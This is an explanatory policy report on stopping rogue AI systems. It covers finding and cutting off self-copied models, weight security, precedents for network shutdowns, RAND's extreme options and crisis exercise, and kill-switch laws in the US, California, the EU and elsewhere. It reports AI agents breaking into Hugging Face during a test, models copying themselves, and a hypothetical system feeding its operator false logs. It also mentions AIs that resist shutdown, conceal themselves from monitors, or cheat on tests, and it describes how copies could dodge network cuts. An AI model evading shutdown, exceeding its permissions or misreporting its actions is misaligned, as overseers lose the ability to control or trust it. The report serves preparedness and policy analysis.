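Barnett and colleagues suggest using a stray copy's internet address as the starting point for finding the hardware it runs on. In their optimistic scenario, the model has spread to only a few data centers that are easy to locate. In their pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer computers or on a botnet, a network of machines taken over without their owners' knowledge. Barnett and colleagues conclude that finding the copies in that case could be very difficult or "effectively impossible".

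They also suggest looking for AI-written text, which might help to identify accounts that a copy uses. Watermarks, hidden patterns that software adds to a model's output, would make such text easier to recognize, but anyone who runs their own copy can usually leave out that software. Detectors that work without a watermark would have to pick out one model's text from the huge amount that other models produce legitimately.

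Cutting off what a copy needs may be easier than finding the copy. Barnett and colleagues propose strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, so that a rogue model would have trouble renting machines or earning money. Models did best at these stages in AISI's tests, where some tasks involved passing identity checks, so weak checks may achieve little. Strong checks could block copies that would otherwise need no human help, but they would not affect a copy on hardware that its user already owns.

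Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of measures for halting AI. "High" means no technical hurdles remain, "medium" means implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists. They call the ratings preliminary, and they do not rate the emergency measures for tracking down rogue models.

| Measure | Readiness | What it would do about stray copies |
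|---|---|---|
| Track chip sales through makers and distributors | High | Show who bought the chips, but not what runs on them |
| Inspect data centers periodically | High | Find copies only at known sites |
| Build location tracking into chips | Low | Help to find servers, but only those with new chips |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low | Reach copies in people's homes |
| Limit the release of open models | High | Prevent new public copies, but not recall old ones |
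| Secure the weights of closed models | Medium | Prevent theft |
| Make models that run only on specific hardware | Low | Make a stolen copy useless elsewhere |
| Make models that resist further training | Low | Keep people from adding dangerous skills to a copy |

The ready measures mostly work before a model spreads or at large known sites. The ratings cover only technical readiness, and politics may be the bigger obstacle. Limiting open releases is rated "high" because a developer can decline to publish. But the leading open models in 2026 came from Chinese companies, so an American or European limit would have left them available. Governments would also be reluctant to give up the benefits of open models. AISI, for example, uses them in some of its safety research and points out that their users can keep data private and don't depend on a provider that might change the model.

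Monitoring home computers would be far more intrusive than inspecting data centers. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments can avoid it, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous activities come to need very little computing power. The memory calculation suggests that a government might have to decide fairly soon whether to monitor home computers.

### Securing the weights before an emergency

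Halting a model does not stop stolen copies, so the weights have to be secure before anyone knows there is an emergency. In July, OpenAI locked down the affected weights only after the break-in.

A strict limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored helps protect them. A 525 GB copy takes 70 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, nearly five days at 10 megabits per second, and about 49 days at 1 megabit per second. At the slowest of these speeds, a thief would have copied about 17 percent of the weights in the eight and a half days before OpenAI began to stop its agents in July, and an incomplete copy would probably be of little use.

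A limit like this would not interfere with answering customers, because text is very little data. The developer would need a separate, closely guarded route for sending weights to its cloud partners, and a thief would try to use it. An insider could also carry out the weights on a storage device. These problems help explain why Barnett and colleagues rate weight security "medium" even though the individual techniques are familiar.

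One argument for limiting spending on security is that if open models match a closed one within four to eight months, security keeps that capability out of other people's hands only for those months. This argument is weaker for the withheld models, whose lead is larger, and it assumes that open developers will keep publishing comparable models. Even a few months would matter if defenders used that time to fix the flaws that a stolen model could exploit.

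Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. They say such a halt would depend on weight security and control of the chips, among other things. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development, and they want the Off Switch to lead eventually to a worldwide halt. But the case for securing weights early doesn't depend on that view, since even someone who expects only an occasional emergency needs to know that the developer has every copy.

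A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own interface, as Mistral did for 23 days. This gives it time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. But OpenAI took more than twice as long to act on the first signs of trouble with its agents, so a problem that took that long to recognize would have been found only after Mistral's weights were public.

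## What could be done against copies running worldwide?

If responders can't find the machines running copies of a model, they can try to cut the copies' network connections instead. This is not a halt, because a disconnected copy keeps computing, but the copy can no longer attack anyone outside its own network, send its weights elsewhere or coordinate with other copies. The cut can range from a single address or building to a country or, in principle, the whole internet.

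### Blocking an address, a building or a country

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and the neighbors pass this on. A network can cut off an address by withdrawing the announcement, or by leaving it in place and discarding the traffic.

Any network can block an address for itself. Spamhaus claims in *Another one bytes the dust* that its lists of suspect addresses stop most botnet spam at the mail servers that use them. A shared list of addresses used by rogue copies could protect subscribers in the same way. But if a copy attacks through a hacked machine, blocking that machine's address only forces the copy to find another.

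Cutting off a building from the internet takes the cooperation of every network that connects it. McColo, a hosting company with machines in San Jose, California, rented servers to criminals who used them to control botnets. On November 11, 2008, after a Washington Post investigation, the two networks that linked McColo to the internet cut it off. The security company IronPort saw the connection drop at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time and spam fall immediately, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008). Spamhaus measured a fall of about 60 percent.

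Four days later, McColo bought a connection from a reseller, which linked it to the European network Telia. Telia cancelled the connection within hours, but that may have been enough time for infected computers to switch to a new control center. eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies* reports an estimate by the security company FireEye that thousands had probably switched to one in Russia. An AI agent could use such a gap to copy its weights elsewhere, which can take little more than an hour on a fast connection.

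The more paths there are, the more likely responders are to miss one. If they have an independent 95 percent chance of closing each path in time, their chance of closing all of them is 90 percent with two paths, 36 percent with 20, and less than 1 percent with 100. They also have to keep anyone from selling the building a new connection, which responders failed to do in the McColo cut.

National shutdowns show how fast a government can cut many networks at once. In Egypt, networks began withdrawing their address announcements en masse at about 22:00 on January 27, 2011, according to CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet and Cell Services* (2011). The last provider, Noor, went offline four days after the others, according to Converge Digest's *Renesys* (2011). Noor served banks and the stock exchange, which may explain the delay.

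Iran can cut its international connections more simply, because nearly all of its international traffic passes through one state-run gateway. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that on January 8 traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had nearly ceased by 18:45. About 3 percent of the networks that monitors normally reach still responded, possibly because the state had exempted some users.

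| Case | Who cut the connection | How long it took | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Two private networks | Immediate effect, after years of warnings | A new connection four days later |
| Egypt, 2011 | Internet providers, as part of a government shutdown | Four days for the last provider | Noor's customers, until then |
| Iran, January 2026 | State gateway | 2 hours 15 minutes | About 3 percent of normal responses |
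| Iran, from February 28, 2026 | State gateway | Connectivity down to about 1 percent after 24 hours | Approved networks and some with foreign connections |

The last of these shutdowns continued until May 26. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that some apparent survivors, including the content delivery company ArvanCloud, reached the global internet through foreign networks without using the gateway. Iran also has a domestic network designed to work without outside connections. Copies of a model inside a country cut off in this way would lose contact with copies outside, but could still cooperate with each other.

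Checking that a cut has worked is also difficult. Iran's gateway discarded traffic while 80 to 88 percent of the country's address blocks were still announced to the rest of the internet, so anyone watching only the announcements would have missed the shutdown. Scans of individual machines were also unreliable. The scanning service kept machines that had stopped responding on its list for up to 72 hours, and after service returned, the gateway sent fake replies that looked like millions of extra machines. Officials who asked a hundred networks to isolate a data center would need to test each path themselves.

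### RAND's three extreme options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures that the United States could conceivably still take, quickly and alone, if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

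**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead detonated in space would create a pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground and can burn out electronics. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

The servers might survive an electromagnetic pulse. Long cables pick up far more of the pulse than short wires, and a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold. The pulse could therefore do more damage to the power grid than to the data centers, and a data center with full diesel tanks might keep running while nearby homes had no electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions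 for success would hold, and that the pulse may not be a viable option.

A global internet shutdown would keep the AI from making more copies of itself and coordinating them, but it would not remove the existing copies. It would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the industrial systems that run critical infrastructure. Vermeer examines three targets for such a shutdown.

| Target | What responders would have to do | How the AI might get around it | Vermeer's judgement |
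|---|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Make nearly all the largest backbone networks, most of them probably foreign, withdraw their announcements at once | Set up routes through smaller networks | Highly challenging |
| DNS, the internet's address book | Shut down 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them American | Use numeric addresses or stored records | Perhaps the more tractable |
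| Exchanges and undersea cables | Disconnect cables at hundreds of sites | Use private links and satellites | Likely infeasible |

Attacking DNS would be too slow to stop anything within hours. Other servers keep copies of the root records, so most lookups would keep working until those copies expired, which Vermeer expects to take about a day. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, even though hundreds of smaller exchanges would remain.

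Shutting down the internet would also hinder the responders. Vermeer points out that people would have to coordinate the removal of the AI without it. Developers and cloud companies send many of their stop commands over the internet, so they would have to stop every copy they could reach before anyone shut it down.

**AI tools against a rogue AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and remove it. Either could in principle spread as widely as the rogue AI, but it would also enter uninvolved people's computers and might itself escape control.

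Safeguards could weaken these tools. The rogue AI could exploit a kill switch in the vermin, and strict human control might make the hunter too slow to win. But defenders could run the hunter in large data centers, while the rogue AI had to find computing power on scattered machines. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but highly speculative.

He suggests starting with the hunting tools, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order makes sense because the hunting tools need a working network to spread. But it also leaves the rogue AI connected while they work, and a failed hunt would give it more time to copy itself.

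### RAND's crisis exercise

RAND also tested how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario run four times from spring 2025. The 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

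Participants couldn't settle on a response in the first half because it depended on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw no way to mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

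They did identify steps worth taking no matter who or what was behind an attack. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and drones. Isolating a suspect data center can therefore begin before the attacker is identified.

Other questions stayed open even after the participants knew the cause:

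- Every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons.
- Every group wanted to shut down compromised vehicles, robots and infrastructure, but participants judged the government's ability to do so poor and didn't know which systems to choose.
- In two groups, some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

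All four groups thought the crisis required international cooperation, including with China, and wanted a back channel set up beforehand. One group noted that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organize that cooperation.

The exercise is better evidence about what officials would argue over than about how long they would take. Each run lasted two hours, and the organizers revealed the attacker's identity halfway through. In the real Hugging Face case, OpenAI took days to suspect its own agents, even though it had records that could show whether they were responsible. Officials without such records might take longer.

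### Is it worth slowing copies that nobody can stop?

Vermeer concludes that preventing the crisis is imperative if no effective remedy exists. Many participants in the exercise also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. The two studies are not independent, since Vermeer also worked on the exercise, but the network cases support both. McColo found a new connection within days, and even a government with a central gateway did not close every path.

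These cases show how hard it is to reach every copy. Slowing the copies' spread is easier, and it could matter a great deal to people trying to remove them. Suppose responders find and remove a fixed share of the copies each day. The share they need just to keep the number from growing depends on how quickly the copies double:

daily share = 1 − 2^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in days

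| Copies double every | Share that responders must remove each day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% |
| 3 days | 21% |
| 7 days | 9% |

Lengthening the doubling time from one day to a week would therefore cut the required removals to less than a fifth. The benefit may be temporary. Less than three months after McColo was cut off, Hines (2009) wrote in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* that the drop in spam had not lasted. Cutting off the hosting company Intercage earlier had also lowered spam only briefly before the criminals found other providers, according to CRN's *ISP McColo Shut Down After Connection Found To Spammers*. But even a few weeks of slower growth would give the owners of attacked systems time to cancel stolen passwords and repair the flaws the agents were using.

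Denying the copies large data centers would also restrict them without stopping them. Copies that need only one server each could keep running at smaller sites. But training takes hundreds of times as many chips as running one copy, so scattered copies would struggle to train a comparable successor. They would also have less computing power than the defenders, which is the advantage Vermeer sees for his hunting tools.

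Another approach is to make the targets harder to attack. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, which holds that engineers can design safeguards for critical infrastructure even against a future superintelligence. The post argues that such safeguards, if they worked, would also protect against a criminal, hostile state or company that deliberately used such an AI, and that even open-weight models would then no longer threaten human survival. Participants in RAND's exercise also wanted more resilient infrastructure and backup systems, but this is not evidence that the safeguards would work.

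Part of the disagreement is about how capable the AI is. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, and his doubts about cutting DNS or backbone routes depend on it being clever enough to find other ways to communicate. In Anthropic's published 2026 tests, models copied themselves only in simplified conditions. Blocking addresses and isolating buildings could work much better against copies like those, although no one has tried this against a real outbreak.

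The case for slowing a system with targeted cuts is also much stronger than the case for doing so with a global shutdown. Isolating one building leaves responders' communications working, and they can reconnect it if they picked the wrong one. A global shutdown would slow both the copies and the people removing them.

Targeted cuts depend on networks in several countries acting together, which is easier if they have agreed on contacts and procedures beforehand. Vermeer also recommends such planning. Spamhaus assumed that the reseller that reconnected McColo hadn't heard the news, so a shared warning list might have prevented the reconnection.

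## Who could order a halt, and how quickly would the order take effect?

The networks that cut off McColo acted by choice. If a company refuses to halt an AI system, officials need a law that lets them force it to. As of December 2026 the United States had no law written for that purpose, so officials would have had to adapt laws about exports, electricity or computer crime.

The bills and orders of 2026 mix a duty to be able to halt with a power to order a halt. The duty requires a company to build a switch and keep it working, while the power lets an official decide when the company must use it. SB 1047 contained the duty but named no official who could order a shutdown. The June directive that took Fable 5 offline relied only on the power, and no law had required Anthropic to prepare for such an order.

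### What export controls can stop

US export controls treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The June directive likewise covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

The Commerce Department can issue an export-control order quickly because it can notify a single company that it needs a license without first writing a general rule. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the court review that other agencies' decisions face.

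But the order restricts people's access and gives no clear authority to stop the computing. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' citizenship, Fable 5 would have kept running for Americans. A similar order would have done little to stop OpenAI's agents in July, because they ran inside the company and had no customers. It could even have slowed the response by locking out foreign engineers who were trying to stop them. Export rules also generally exempt freely available information, so they offer little control over a model whose weights are public.

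### Why officials can't simply order the power off

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the power to an escaped AI system. Their conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. They accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened.

Federal emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and grid companies to deliver power. Cutting off one customer because of what its computers are doing would be a very different use of that power. Section 215A is a closer fit. If the President declares a "grid security emergency", the Secretary can, without notice or a hearing, issue orders to protect the grid. An AI agent attacking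 the grid over the internet might justify such a declaration, but one robbing hospitals probably would not.

State utility rules generally protect customers who pay their bills from disconnection, unless their equipment endangers the public or the grid. An AI agent running in a data center can break into computers in another state without making the center's electrical equipment unsafe. A utility that disconnected the data center solely because an official told it to would risk a lawsuit from every company with servers there.

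Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms won't act, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop". A court order also has a technical advantage, because a judge can direct it to the data center's operator, who can disable the generators, while a utility usually can't.

Courts can act within hours in an emergency. A US federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if the harm is immediate. The Justice Department used one in April 2011 against Coreflood, a network of hacked computers. The court let the government replace the servers that controlled the network and send the infected machines a command to stop the malicious program.

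Before that operation, however, officials had to know whom to name, what law the defendants had broken and what the judge should order. An AI system that feeds its own operator false logs, as in the hypothetical case in the Brown paper, would make each of these harder to establish. Preparing the case might take longer than getting the judge's signature.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security would order a halt, and the company, not the government, would carry it out.

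The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The quoted phrase is ambiguous. If it refers to each model separately, the newest systems would escape the duty, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. If it refers to all of a company's large models together, the leading developers are covered. The department would have to update these definitions every year, so it could settle the question.

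Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to write a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The bill's text is weaker on throttling, which appears only in a list of graduated measures that the department must consider when it writes the rule, along with disabling single capabilities and moving customers to an earlier version. The bill also never mentions training, which SB 1047 named first. "Shut down" might cover a model that is still in training, but a developer could argue that the duty does not cover a model it has not yet offered to anyone.

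The department could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The four kinds are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Only the second requires harm. Loss of control means the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition includes a coding assistant that cheats on a test it was supposed to pass honestly.

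The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test in July when they broke into Hugging Face, so the incident most often cited in support of the bill might not have triggered it. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The drafters can't have had this incident in mind, because the text that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

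### Deadlines and penalties in the House bill

The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, so a report could have arrived as late as August 4, six days after the company shut down the last known checkpoint. If the company became aware on June 27, when staff first traced an alert to the agents, the deadline would have been July 12, in the middle of the attack. The department can investigate on its own, but it would usually depend on a company to report an internal incident.

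After an order, the company must, "as soon as practicable," preserve the weights and records, notify users and operators where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The bill sets no number of hours for the shutdown itself, though an order presumably could. The department must then verify the result through an audit, system data, an inspection or other forensic review. Of the American proposals, this one most clearly requires proof that a system has stopped, but it sets no deadline for that verification either.

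A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, with the order in force the whole time. A mistaken order could stand for a week before anyone had to rule on it. If the department failed to rule, the petition would apparently count as denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the court would have no deadline for deciding.

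Violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The higher maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15 percent of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The department could impose either fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Another clause, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene, is the stronger threat to a large developer determined to keep a system running.

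The bill, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House, was not law in December 2026. It lapses with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers had reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI.

### Kennedy's emergency button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, but the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. The bill would not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 but disagreed that it should.

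On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to speed up the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The Senate never voted on the bill's merits, though the headline suggests a decision by the whole chamber. The bill was not law in December. Representative Thomas Kean has introduced separate kill-switch legislation in the House, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the current proposals.

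### California's proposal

On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state agencies to consult experts and report by November 16 on several ideas. One was a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organization would verify "on an ongoing basis", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not require companies to do anything about shutdown. Newsom admitted at the signing that the term kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

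*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a proposal from California agencies, would let state officials order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed, and they would investigate afterward (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

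California's trigger fits an emergency better than the House bill's because state officials could act on a threat, while federal officials would have to determine that an incident "has occurred". A catastrophic threat is also a higher bar than an unintended goal, so the state would have fewer excuses to intervene over something trivial. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain their systems.

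Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies and their cloud providers would have to prepare together to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would periodically test these procedures and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The agencies concede that a model running on independent outside servers is hard to disable, and they treat a complete shutdown as a last resort.

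Developers would also have 48 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 if catastrophe was imminent, down from the present 15 days. If the clock again started on June 27, OpenAI's report would have been due by June 29, twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face. But someone at the company would first have had to recognize the alert as an incident, and nobody did.

Independent testing can't start immediately. The state has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The testers also might not be fully independent. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. To address this, the recommendations include licenses that the state could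 revoke and suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies.

None of this binds anyone until the legislature passes it. Lawmakers could introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants to work with them on it. Past bills give some reason to doubt that it will pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. The paper predates the July attack, which may have changed what legislators will accept.

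### Europe, the UK and China

Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The duty covers only that system in that setting, so a bank could stop its own credit-scoring tool while the underlying model kept serving everyone else. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so the duty did not yet apply in December 2026.

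Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since August 2026. They set no deadline in hours and apply only to the European market, so a developer could comply by withdrawing the model from Europe and continuing to run it elsewhere.

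A proposed amendment in the UK Parliament, which had not become law, would combine emergency powers with drills and a right for companies to challenge an order. Its drills address a weakness that the American federal bill does not, because they would show how long officials take to reach the right engineer as well as whether the switch works.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI already let regulators order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a model under development inside a company. A voluntary national framework, updated in 2025, treats loss of human control as a risk and recommends emergency controls, but nobody faces a penalty for ignoring it.

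The table compares the measures by how a halt would work in practice.

| Measure | Who can order a halt | Deadline for stopping | Test beforehand | Proof afterward | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department, and only for foreigners' access | Set by each order | None | None specific to AI | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | None in hours | None | Company confirms, department verifies | House bill |
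| AI Emergency Button Act | Nobody outside the company | None that Kennedy mentioned | None that Kennedy mentioned | None that Kennedy mentioned | Blocked on the fast track |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Order takes effect at once | Periodic and independent | State investigation | Need legislation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | None in hours | None for shutdown | None specific to shutdown | In force |

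An order that takes effect immediately does not set a deadline for completing the halt. The June directive also took effect immediately, and Fable 5 stayed available for more than four and a half hours afterward.

### The argument over the power

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (quoted by DW). The House bill would supply both, so officials would know which department decides and what it may order, and companies would know how to appeal. *AI models are escaping their cages*, published by Lieu's office, adds that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies have asked the government to help build tools for pacing AI development. Their statement is evidence of concern inside the industry, but pacing development is a different task from halting a system within hours.

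Critics, including the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, worry about misuse, false assurance and disruption. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

Under the House bill, the Homeland Security Secretary would decide whether to order a halt, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill is also fairly clear about what would be shut off, but less clear about when an order would be justified. An official who wanted to punish a company could find some unintended goal in almost any AI system, and the same department would rule on the first appeal. The requirement that an order be "proportionate" helps,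 but a court might not enforce it for weeks. Information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders could struggle to check whether an order was justified.

The bill probably would not have allowed the June order, because it mostly covers AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, whereas Amazon complained that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. But the Commerce Department could still have issued the same directive, because the bill doesn't limit export controls. The risk of misuse that critics describe therefore already exists, and companies have fewer protections now than the bill would give them. Congress could reduce that risk by making the bill's procedure the only way to order a commercial model offline in an emergency.

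The stronger objection is that the House bill would give false assurance. A company would not have to show that its shutdown switch works until officials ordered the company to use it. The standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary, and a technical defect that breaks the rules would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown on September 20 would probably have gone unpunished, because the company improved its shutdown systems within eleven days. Some leniency is sensible because companies that fear fines will test less, but it makes much less sense when testing isn't required.

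Paul worried about disruption and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Under the House bill's thresholds, most would not, but their software could still stop working if it relied on a model that the government ordered offline. The department would have to consider critical infrastructure when it wrote its rule, and could require developers to be able to move customers to an earlier version. That would protect the doctors only if the earlier version did not have the same problem.

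Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals on different grounds, for settling who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how anyone would stop it. This is a little unfair to the House bill, which lists what a developer must be able to do and has officials check the result, and to California's recommendations, which go further. But the criticism holds for systems outside the developer's control. In the Brown paper's hypothetical case, the mid-sized firm running the agent would probably fall below the $500 million threshold. The bill would cover the developer, which could not switch the agent off, but would impose no duty on the building's owner, who could. An order would therefore reach only the developer.
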